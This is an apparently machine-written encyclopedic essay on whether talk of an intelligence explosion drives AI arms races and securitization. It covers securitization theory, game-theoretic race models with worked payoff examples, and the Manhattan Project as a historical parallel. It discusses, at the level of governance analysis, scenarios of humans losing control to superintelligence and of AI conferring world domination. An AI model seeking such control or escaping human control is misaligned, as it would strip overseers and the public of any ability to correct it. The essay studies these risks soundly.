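# Whether talk of an intelligence explosion fuels AI arms races and securitization

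## The charge and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that would begin when AI does the work of improving AI. Some researchers in AI governance, the study of how states and companies should handle AI, think such an explosion could give whoever leads it a decisive advantage. Critics say that describing the future this way does harm now, because governments that come to believe it turn towards secrecy, national-security control and racing, whether or not progress turns out to be fast. Defenders reply that an explosion is a real possibility and that not discussing it is the greater risk.

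### What the prize would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires parity with the most competent humans on most tasks, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires it in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs.

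An intelligence explosion would be one way of getting from AGI to superintelligence. AI systems would help research and engineer the next generation of AI, which would help more with the generation after it, and so on. The improvements could come from software alone, or also from better chips and a greater capacity to manufacture them. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have any effect.

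Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. An intelligence explosion implies a fast takeoff.

The term for the prize, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination". A larger economy or a better missile does not meet that standard. Readers of the book tested the definition against history in the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group. One proposed Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires with a few hundred men each. Others objected that smallpox and local rebels were responsible for much of their success.

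Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage, argue that such an advantage turns rivalry over AI into a race in the proper sense, because a race needs a finish line. Nobody runs a GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the contest, whereas world domination would. Without a decisive advantage, losing would also be much less frightening, since the losers could catch up later and could resist the leader together in the meantime.

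### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Securitization is a term from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. It describes a process in which a speaker with some authority declares that something threatens the survival of a thing worth protecting. If the relevant audience accepts this, the speaker can take exceptional measures that normal politics would not allow, such as emergency powers, secret budgets or suspended rules. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) summarises the school's view of security as a status that people confer on an issue by framing it successfully, rather than an objective condition. Framing is the choice of what a description puts first, such as a prize, a shared danger or an ordinary technology. A securitized threat can still be real, and a real threat such as an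 asteroid on course for Earth would also need securitizing.

In an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". This is an example of securitizing language, with a speaker, a threat and something to protect (the United States and the West). It is also an example of the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are in an AI contest that one of them will win. But securitization also requires the audience's consent, which Andreessen's statement cannot guarantee. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) makes the same point about American attempts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. These attempts succeed only if European firms, publics and policymakers accept them, and many of them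 have commercial reasons not to.

Acceptance also does not determine which measures follow. Guo and Zhang took official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025 and measured which terms occur near one another more often than chance would produce. The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese. They conclude that all three governments securitized AI but used quite different means: product certification in Europe, sector-by-sector risk management in the United States, and control of content and social order in China. Part of the difference could be explained by the kinds of text compared, since one is a binding statute and another an executive order. A shared vocabulary of risk is also weak evidence that anyone accepted a threat to survival. Still, the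 study gives reason not to assume that alarm leads straight to racing, since a government can treat AI as a danger and respond with administrative rules.

Securitization also differs by who needs protecting. National securitization concerns one country, while what scholars call macrosecuritization concerns humanity as a whole. The two can support opposite responses to an AI race. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race: a rival might overtake the United States, the race might trigger a war, or humans might lose control to machines far more intelligent than they are. The same paragraph about superintelligence can raise both the first fear and the last. Fear of being overtaken is a reason to speed up, while fear of losing control is a reason to slow down and to want the rival to do the same, because the winner would lose control too.

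The rival's reaction fits the idea of a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response, even if neither side wants a fight. The dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and attack has the advantage over defence.

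AI scores badly on the first count. Software is harder to count than planes and missiles, which satellites can photograph, and Rendall and colleagues add that even developers' own tests of what their AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. The second count is in dispute. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making it possible to build a missile shield that stops every missile. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence had devised them. But even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

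### The charge

Talk of an AI arms race was already common in the press when scholars began to worry about it. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of rhetoric by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "arms race" headlines from Wired in August 2017 and the Wall Street Journal in March 2018. The charge descends from *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which came out between those two dates and examined the possible effects of such language. The two Cambridge researchers presented it at a conference on AI, ethics and society, where it shared the best paper prize.

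They wrote that the race rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy: companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. Their contribution was to treat the race narrative itself as a source of risk, alongside an actual race. The harms they named included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They asked how the research community should respond, and looked for other ways to describe the technology that might encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, also distinguished the narrative from an actual race and added that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precaution and dialogue less likely.

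A further danger arises if somebody wins the race. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, reporting on a workshop that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh both attended, listed among the pitfalls of a race that most people might never share in the technology's benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn more starkly that if AGI confers a decisive strategic advantage, a group or even one individual controlling it could dominate the world for malevolent ends. These dangers are worth keeping apart because their remedies differ. Better safety practice might make a race less hazardous but would do nothing to stop the winner from becoming a tyrant. A change of language might calm the rhetoric without stopping two governments from racing.

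The 2018 work concerned AI leadership in general. Applied to the intelligence explosion, the charge is a causal chain that begins when researchers describe a prize so large that whoever wins it first need never fear anyone again. Officials accept the claim but may focus mostly on the prize, since the caveats and the warnings about losing control are harder to turn into policy. They then adopt exceptional measures, starting a crash programme, banning sales to the rival and setting aside safety rules as a handicap. The rival sees these measures, cannot verify the intentions behind them, and responds with similar ones.

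That last link feeds back into the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions:

- that AGI is feasible soon;
- that controlling it while competitors do not would give a decisive advantage;
- that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage;
- that some other actor is racing already or will be.

The fourth is a claim about other people's behaviour, and a government can make it true by starting to race. Officials who were wrong about their rival at first may be right a few years later, and will feel vindicated. The strength of the incentive to race depends on the payoffs each side believes it faces, which formal models of racing study.

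People can make the charge without doubting the intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues take superintelligence seriously, and write that the "very possibility" of its giving someone control of the world could set off a security dilemma and an arms race. They also note that states have sometimes gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain decisive power, and that such a war over AI is less likely for now partly because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But officials who dismiss it will also underestimate the danger of losing control, which is close to what the defenders say about silence.

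### Why none of this needs a fast takeoff

The charge can hold even if AI improves gradually, because each step in it depends on what people believe about the prize and about each other, and they act on those beliefs before anyone has superintelligence. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* argues that the belief that an arms race is under way is likely by itself to speed up risky development. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the competitive race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI exists. The second possibility places the danger before any takeoff.

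The logic of racing does not depend on how quickly AI improves either. As the reference entry *AI race* notes, the best-known formal model, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, fits any technology where the first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and developers can go faster by relaxing precautions. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes similar pressure without superintelligence. New military tools tend to be most dangerous in a "break-in period" just after their introduction, and states in intense competition have a reason to deploy them during it. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction, the intelligence explosion makes the first two assumptions easier to believe, but a person could hold all four without it.

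A serious objection is that a decisive advantage may only be credible if change is very fast, in which case anyone who believes in such an advantage already believes in a fast takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued along these lines in KatjaGrace's reading group. He calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional unless change was rapid. Kokotajlo (2019) argued the opposite in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by analogy with historical cases. A few months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he reported that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed" and offered a repaired version.

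Two things weaken the objection. First, Christiano's calculation is about a small project, whereas the United States and China each start with a large share of the world's economy and armed forces, so they would need a far smaller multiple. Second, "slow" is relative in this literature. Kokotajlo's soft takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the pace. If the Industrial Revolution took a century, this takeoff would take one to ten years, which is short enough to alarm a defence ministry.

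The charge does not depend on speed, though speed probably strengthens it. A government can wait and see if it expects to have ten years to copy a rival's breakthrough, but not if it expects to have only ten weeks.

### Four questions for each case

The chain is plausible on paper, and so are plenty of chains that never happened. To find out whether it operated in a particular episode, one needs answers to the same four questions every time:

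1. Who made the claim, and in what words?
2. What uptake is documented, meaning evidence that an official read, repeated or acted on the claim?
3. What measure followed: secrecy, spending, denial of technology to a rival, or weaker oversight?
4. Would the measure probably have followed anyway?

The exact words matter because "this could end badly for everyone" and "whoever gets this first wins" are different claims, even when the same author makes both. Uptake and measures need separate entries because one often occurs without the other. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. This is striking uptake, but it is not a measure, because the recommendation did not itself fund a programme or classify any research.

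The last question is the hardest, and no document settles it outright. Great powers competed over technology long before anyone wrote about superintelligence, and they have commercial and ordinary military reasons to want better AI. If officials were planning the same measure before they encountered the claim, the claim probably had little effect. If they cite it only in speeches, and never in the papers where they weigh options, they may have adopted it to justify a decision they had already made. But an idea can shape what advisers take for granted without being cited, so a lack of documented uptake is weaker evidence than it seems that the idea had no influence.

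## How belief in a decisive prize changes the incentive to race

The charge that talk of an intelligence explosion fuels arms races depends on governments becoming more willing to race as the prize grows. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, mostly supports this, but it also shows that fear of a disaster can outweigh desire for the prize.

### Trading safety for speed

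*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

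In the model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this assumes a disaster hits all teams equally. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model caps e at 1, although teams could hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Believing in a decisive strategic advantage amounts to believing that e is close to 1, since the losers would live at the winner's mercy.

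The last variable, μ, measures how much skill matters. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and μ. If μ is large, the more skilled team usually wins, so skimping on safety gains little. If μ is small, a team can take the lead by dropping precautions, and when μ is close to zero no team takes any.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They began with the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. They thought this was close to the real state of AI research, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose one of n teams trims its safety slightly. Its chance of winning goes up by an amount proportional to 1/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. Against that, it takes on extra risk in the 1/n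 of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With μ = 1 and two teams, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster at full enmity and zero at half. With five teams, the chance is 80% at full enmity and 60% at half. So a belief that raises enmity raises the danger, even though every team is responding sensibly to the others.

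Less intuitively, the race is safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. At half enmity, however, public knowledge (42%) is safer than private knowledge (56%). Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team that gambles is less likely to beat a large field. At half enmity and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

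None of this supports keeping quiet about an intelligence explosion, because the information in the model is about who is ahead, and every team knows from the start what the prize is worth. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy about capabilities could make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

### A worked example

The model has no separate variable for how dangerous people believe haste is. The closest is μ, which sets how much speed a team can gain by giving up safety.

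Suppose a government values its own victory at 100, a disaster at 0 and its rival's victory at V, and suppose that nothing it does will change the rival's conduct. If it goes cautiously, there is a 5% risk of disaster, and if no disaster occurs it wins 30% of the time. If it races, the risk of disaster is 20%, and if no disaster occurs it wins 60% of the time. Then:

Value of caution = 0.95 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × V)

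Value of racing = 0.80 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × V)

| Value of a rival's victory (V) | Caution | Racing | Caution is better if the risk from racing exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81.7 | 73.6 | 11.2% |
| 56.5 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 20% |
| 20 | 41.8 | 54.4 | 38.5% |
| 0 | 28.5 | 48.0 | 52.5% |

If V = 80, losing is about as bad as losing a large export market, and the government should be careful. If V falls to 20, losing is close to subjugation, and the government should race even though racing is four times as likely as being careful to end in disaster.

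Talk of an intelligence explosion lowers V, because the loser might never catch up, and raises the perceived risk from racing, because machines that improve themselves very quickly would be hard to control. An official who considers only the decisive advantage lowers V from 80 to 20 and starts racing. An official who considers only the loss of control leaves V at 80, puts the risk from racing at perhaps 40%, and becomes more cautious. For an official who considers both, racing and caution nearly tie, at 40.8 and 41.8. The same briefing could therefore make a government more or less inclined to race, depending on which of the two points its officials consider.

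The kind of risk the official hears about also matters. Suppose she concludes that superintelligence is dangerous however carefully it is built, and puts the risk at 30% even with caution. At V = 20, racing is then the better choice unless it raises the risk above about 55%. "This will probably kill us all" is a weaker argument against racing than "hurrying makes it more likely to kill us all", because the first can lead to fatalism.

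Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why hurrying in particular should add to the danger. If a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers get half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. And tests that reveal a dangerous system achieve little if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping. They also set out the reply from proponents of racing, which is that the best systems are the most informative to study and may help with the research, so slowing down AI would slow down safety work too. That reply is fair for technical research but much less convincing for laws, treaties and institutions, which take time whatever AI can do.

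### When the rival can choose too

A real rival reacts, so the example leaves out half the problem. Two games compete to describe the other half.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, both sides do best by holding back, but each holds back only if it expects the other to. Parties to a treaty in a prisoner's dilemma want to cheat even when they are certain the other side is complying, so the treaty needs penalties severe enough to deter them. In a trust dilemma, the treaty only needs to let each side see that the other is complying.

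Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, worked out when each game applies. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Whichever develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either of them accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

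(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If c is larger than that gain, the game becomes a coordination game with the structure of a trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues assign no values to the variables, so despite their title, they do not settle which game the United States and China are playing.

The inequality contains the same two beliefs as the worked example. Suppose A = 100 and x = 0.3, which are also invented numbers. A country then accelerates if the shared cost is below 4 when B is 80, or below 16 when B is 20. A country that believes in a decisive prize will therefore accept four times as much danger, but a strong enough belief in the danger would still stop it from accelerating.

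A second version of the RAND game adds timing. Each round, countries choose their pace again and earn ordinary returns from AI, until AGI arrives and ends the game. The incentive to race depends on how the temptation to accelerate, minus the shared cost, compares with any advantage the slower pace has in the meantime. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, this net temptation counts for only a ninth of its value. If the chance is 50%, it counts in full. The threat of retaliation, which sustains cooperation in many repeated games, also weakens when there may be no next round. So a forecast that AGI is near can undermine cooperation even if it doesn't address the size of the prize.

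Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states face a trust dilemma. They start from the two premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. If both are true, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that tries it.

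The first danger is war. A rational and well-informed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres or chip plants before anyone could finish it. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons a rival might not attack. The rival might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. The leader might have kept its project secret, which is unlikely with facilities that large. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race is so close that the leader has no time for safety.

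The state would also have to keep control of what it built. An AI able to overwhelm every other military could overwhelm its maker's too. It would probably have to improve very fast to gain such an advantage, because rivals would otherwise keep up or interfere. The faster it improved, the less time there would be to work out how to control it. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

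Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with a table of payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even far from perfect inspections could be good enough. They think inspection is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that are visible from outside. They concede that inspection would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power.

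The one-in-nine figure comes from payoffs chosen for illustration. The argument is also incomplete because it treats a state as a single person. Concentrated power endangers a democracy, but a leader who expects to hold that power may not mind. The other two dangers deter only officials who believe in them. Katzke and Futerman show that anyone who accepts the premises should fear these dangers, but they don't show that governments do.

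They also give an example of a state that understands the danger and builds a superintelligence anyway. In this example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as equally bad whether China keeps control or loses it, so it builds its own. For restraint to look better, the United States would have to put the chance of China's building one below 10%, and an inspection scheme would have to bring its estimate down that far.

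### Slowing down and stopping

Much of the disagreement arises because "holding back" can mean either going slowly or not building at all. In the RAND model, one of the two countries always develops AGI, so a cautious country can still lose, and it matters how bad losing would be. If an agreement stopped both sides from building AGI, neither would lose.

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from 2026, a philosophy teacher works through the second case. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A state thinking of breaking the agreement therefore compares only the value of winning, W, with the badness of disaster, D. It has no reason to cheat if the probability of disaster is above

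W / (W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The post notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to China, because in this scenario China has stopped.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. A state that held back could not retaliate once its rival had succeeded, so Ash thinks restraint makes no sense unless disaster is well over 50% likely. The worked example gives a similar figure, 52.5%, but for a government that considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster and whose rival is still competing. Ash's argument shows how much a state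 would lose if its rival only pretended to hold back, but not that the state would want to deceive a rival that way itself.

The risk of being deceived still matters a good deal. Suppose winning is worth 10, disaster is worth −90 and has a 20% probability, and the two sides have equal chances if both race. For stopping to be the better choice, a state must be about 44% sure that its rival has stopped if losing is worth −10, and about 71% sure if losing is worth −50. Belief in a decisive advantage therefore makes an agreement to stop harder to reach, because both sides need more assurance, although it gives neither a reason to break the agreement.

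A more optimistic view of winning can give leaders a reason to race. One commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to end ageing has a personal stake in getting it quickly. If winning seems as good as disaster is bad, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. Promises of abundance may undermine an agreement to stop more than fear of the rival does.

Other models reach widely different conclusions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which no catastrophe is large enough to deter the players, because the prospect of coming second destroys the value of waiting. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the United States and China would end up sabotaging each other, although both would grow most by cooperating. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we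 Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This disagreement is a reason not to rely on any single result. A model can show what follows from a set of payoffs, but the payoffs that matter here are those officials believe they face, which cannot be derived from a model.

### Which assumptions are weakest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how easily the choice of payoffs can change the game. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, mutual restraint gives 3 each, mutual racing gives 2 each and a lone holdout gets 0. They then cut mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and cut the lone racer's payoff to 3 because the decisive advantage is doubtful, which leaves racing alone tied with mutual restraint. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits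 of cooperation.

They warn readers to look at the order of the payoffs, not their sizes, but the order also depends on judgements. A sceptic about international cooperation could accept everything they write about the dangers and still reject their last step, that cooperation brings extra benefits. However, they count the dangers only where both sides race. A lone racer would also risk losing control, and if they had lowered its payoff to reflect that, they would have reached a trust dilemma without needing the last step.

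They dispute two of the four assumptions they think racing needs: that controlling AGI would give a decisive advantage, and that some rival is racing or will race.

One argument against a decisive advantage is that no single step in AI progress may be enough to secure it. A country with advanced AI might easily dominate one that had only today's systems, yet not one that was a few months behind. The leader would therefore need a long lead, which is hard to keep. If each improvement at the frontier costs more than the last, followers can catch up more cheaply than leaders can pull away. Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs or steal from the leader. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers. A rival facing permanent defeat could also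 turn to sabotage or missiles. Even a clear lead in software might not quickly become military power, because wars still require large numbers of weapons and robotics has progressed slowly.

These are good reasons for doubt, though the two philosophers do not consider them conclusive. For example, AI might help companies defend their secrets. The point about theft is also awkward for critics of securitization, because the obvious way to stop theft is the secrecy they object to.

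An intelligence explosion is the most serious challenge to this part of their case, because it could turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone could copy or steal the technology. They answer that an explosion would also make humans more likely to lose control, and that a government can't use an advantage no human controls. This will persuade people who already worry about control, but someone confident of keeping it would conclude that an explosion makes the race worth winning.

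Doubt about whether a rival is racing may matter more, because the result in all of these games depends on expectations about the rival. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many leading models were free to download, little of which a country in a real race would allow.

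They take no position on what a government should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, arguing that no government could be certain of that. Some officials may still feel certain. In the RAND model, such officials should always accelerate, however large the danger, because the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the worked example, they should not always race, because each government's haste adds its own risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change if a second racer made catastrophe more likely. That seems probable if the danger comes from a developer losing control of its own system, since either of two careless developers could do so. But an official who is told that the race is inevitable, and not how much danger a second racer would add, has a reason to join it whatever the prize is worth.

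## The atomic bomb: scientists who warned of a German weapon

The atomic bomb is the clearest historical case of scientists telling a government about a decisive weapon, and it is the model for modern calls for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. The scientists were right that a bomb was possible but overestimated how close Germany was to having one, which the Americans learned only late in the war.

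### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard visited Albert Einstein at his summer cottage on Long Island. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled, and Stoff writes in *The “Einstein Letter”* that Szilard saw only one explanation, a German atomic bomb. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein’s Fateful Letter* (2020), he and two other émigré physicists, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, at first wanted to keep Germany away from the uranium ore of the Belgian Congo, and Einstein knew the Belgian queen. In the end they wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt.

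According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Einstein told President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium would probably release large amounts of power and that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable. He believed the German government was supporting this research and urged the United States to do the same. Nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction, and the physicists expected a bomb so heavy that, according to Not Even Past, it would have to travel by boat. Their claim was closer to a warning that a dangerous man might get the bomb first than to a prediction that whoever got it first would win.

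Roosevelt's response to the letter is unusually well documented. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, took more than two months to get a meeting with him. When Sachs explained the letter on 11 October, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the money. He was persuaded at breakfast the next day, and a week later he told Einstein that he had set up a committee. The Department of Energy's historians say he acted because he thought the country could not risk Hitler alone having such bombs.

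Roosevelt accepted the warning but spent very little on it for a long time. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999) calls his response quick but cautious. The committee asked for graphite and uranium oxide for experiments at Columbia University, and the first government money, in February 1940, came to $6,000, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) puts total American spending at $15 million over the first three years and about $1.8 billion over the next three.

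### The British report

The technical case changed after Britain set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, in spring 1940 to find out whether a bomb was feasible. The committee drew on work by two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. By July 1941 it had concluded that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction, would make an enormous explosion. It also concluded that a bomb could be ready in about two years and that existing aircraft could carry one.

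Roosevelt now had specific plans for a bomb, including a weight, a method and a date. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's influence to these plans and to the standing of the scientists behind them. Fear of Germany also contributed, because the report reminded American officials that fission had been discovered in Germany and that a large part of a Berlin research institute was working on uranium.

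The findings nearly got lost because Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, filed his copy away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied, and then took the results to Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley. A draft had also gone to Vannevar Bush, who was organising American science for the war.

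On 9 October 1941 Bush briefed Roosevelt, who told him to move fast but not to go beyond research and development. An American review in November agreed with the British on the essentials and estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt gave his approval on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, in a handwritten note suggesting that Bush keep the papers in his own safe. Ord dates the major commitment to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took over the project and it got top priority for supplies. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people.

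Historians disagree about how much Einstein's letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that it was vital. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, warns against claiming to know what would have happened without one man, but he thinks Einstein mattered less than people suppose. The spending supports his view. The argument that persuaded Washington in 1941 came from Britain, where Frisch and Peierls had started it without Einstein's help. Still, the letter did lead to a committee and keep the Columbia experiments going.

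The fear behind the letter is harder to dismiss, and Ord calls it a key motive for both the British and the American programmes. All five major powers in the war did some work on a bomb, so a modest American programme needed no special warning, but only the United States expanded that work into a vast industry. The Nuclear Museum considers large-scale work inevitable after Pearl Harbor. The war certainly made the money easier to find, since the whole programme cost about as much as nine days of American war spending. Building a bomb by 1945 probably required both the war and the belief that Germany might be ahead.

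### What the Germans were doing

Einstein was right that Germany had started work on fission. On 29 April 1939, three months before Szilard's visit, German officials held a secret meeting on the subject, and a war office project followed immediately. But Gosling writes that Germany was hardly closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. According to Atomic Archive, the programme never left the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942.

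Some of the reasons were technical. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons, and the Germans rejected graphite, which works well, because they measured it wrongly. That left them dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also spent years on an inefficient reactor layout and probably never realised that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons.

Groves took over the American project a few months after Germany had, in effect, dropped out of the race. The Americans had little reliable intelligence about the German effort until the Alsos mission investigated German science late in the war. Ord finds it surprising that the Allies did so little spying on a programme they feared enough to sabotage.

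Racing without that knowledge could still have been reasonable. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been about as bad as a disaster, and the worked example above favours racing most in that case. It is harder to explain why so little changed once the facts were known. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, was the only scientist to leave the project because the Germans had given up. He left at the end of 1944.

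Warnings about an arms race were far less successful than warnings about Germany. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck wrote that bombing Japanese cities without warning would set off an arms race and make international control less likely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Oppenheimer’, the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (2023) counts their report among the dissenting views that the authorities censored. Szilard, who by then feared an American bomb more than a German one, organised a petition, but it didn't reach the president either.

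This closely matches what critics of intelligence explosion talk predict, because the claim about the weapon reached decision-makers but its caveats did not. However, the scientists worked inside a secret military project, where one general could decide which of their opinions reached his superiors. Researchers who publish their warnings do not face that obstacle.

### Silence as a strategy

Before he wrote to Roosevelt, Szilard had tried to keep his idea secret. He thought of the chain reaction in 1933, told very few people, and handed his patent application to the British Navy to keep it from becoming public. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a study of Szilard by Katja Grace, credits him with foreseeing a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any that existed then.

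The idea stayed secret for about five years, mostly because hardly anyone else had thought of it. News of fission reached the United States in January 1939. Szilard wanted to ask for silence from the two physicists most likely to see what it meant, Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, but he was in bed with a bad cold. Within about a week, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each worked out what it meant. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. Joliot-Curie's team refused, and their second article appeared in *Nature* on 22 April, a week before the secret meeting in Germany.

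Szilard had more success with technical details. He stopped Fermi from publishing his work on graphite, which the Germans continued to misjudge until the end of the war. But this secrecy may have done little to keep Germany from the bomb, because the Germans seem to have missed a correct measurement of graphite that Soviet physicists published in an American journal in 1940.

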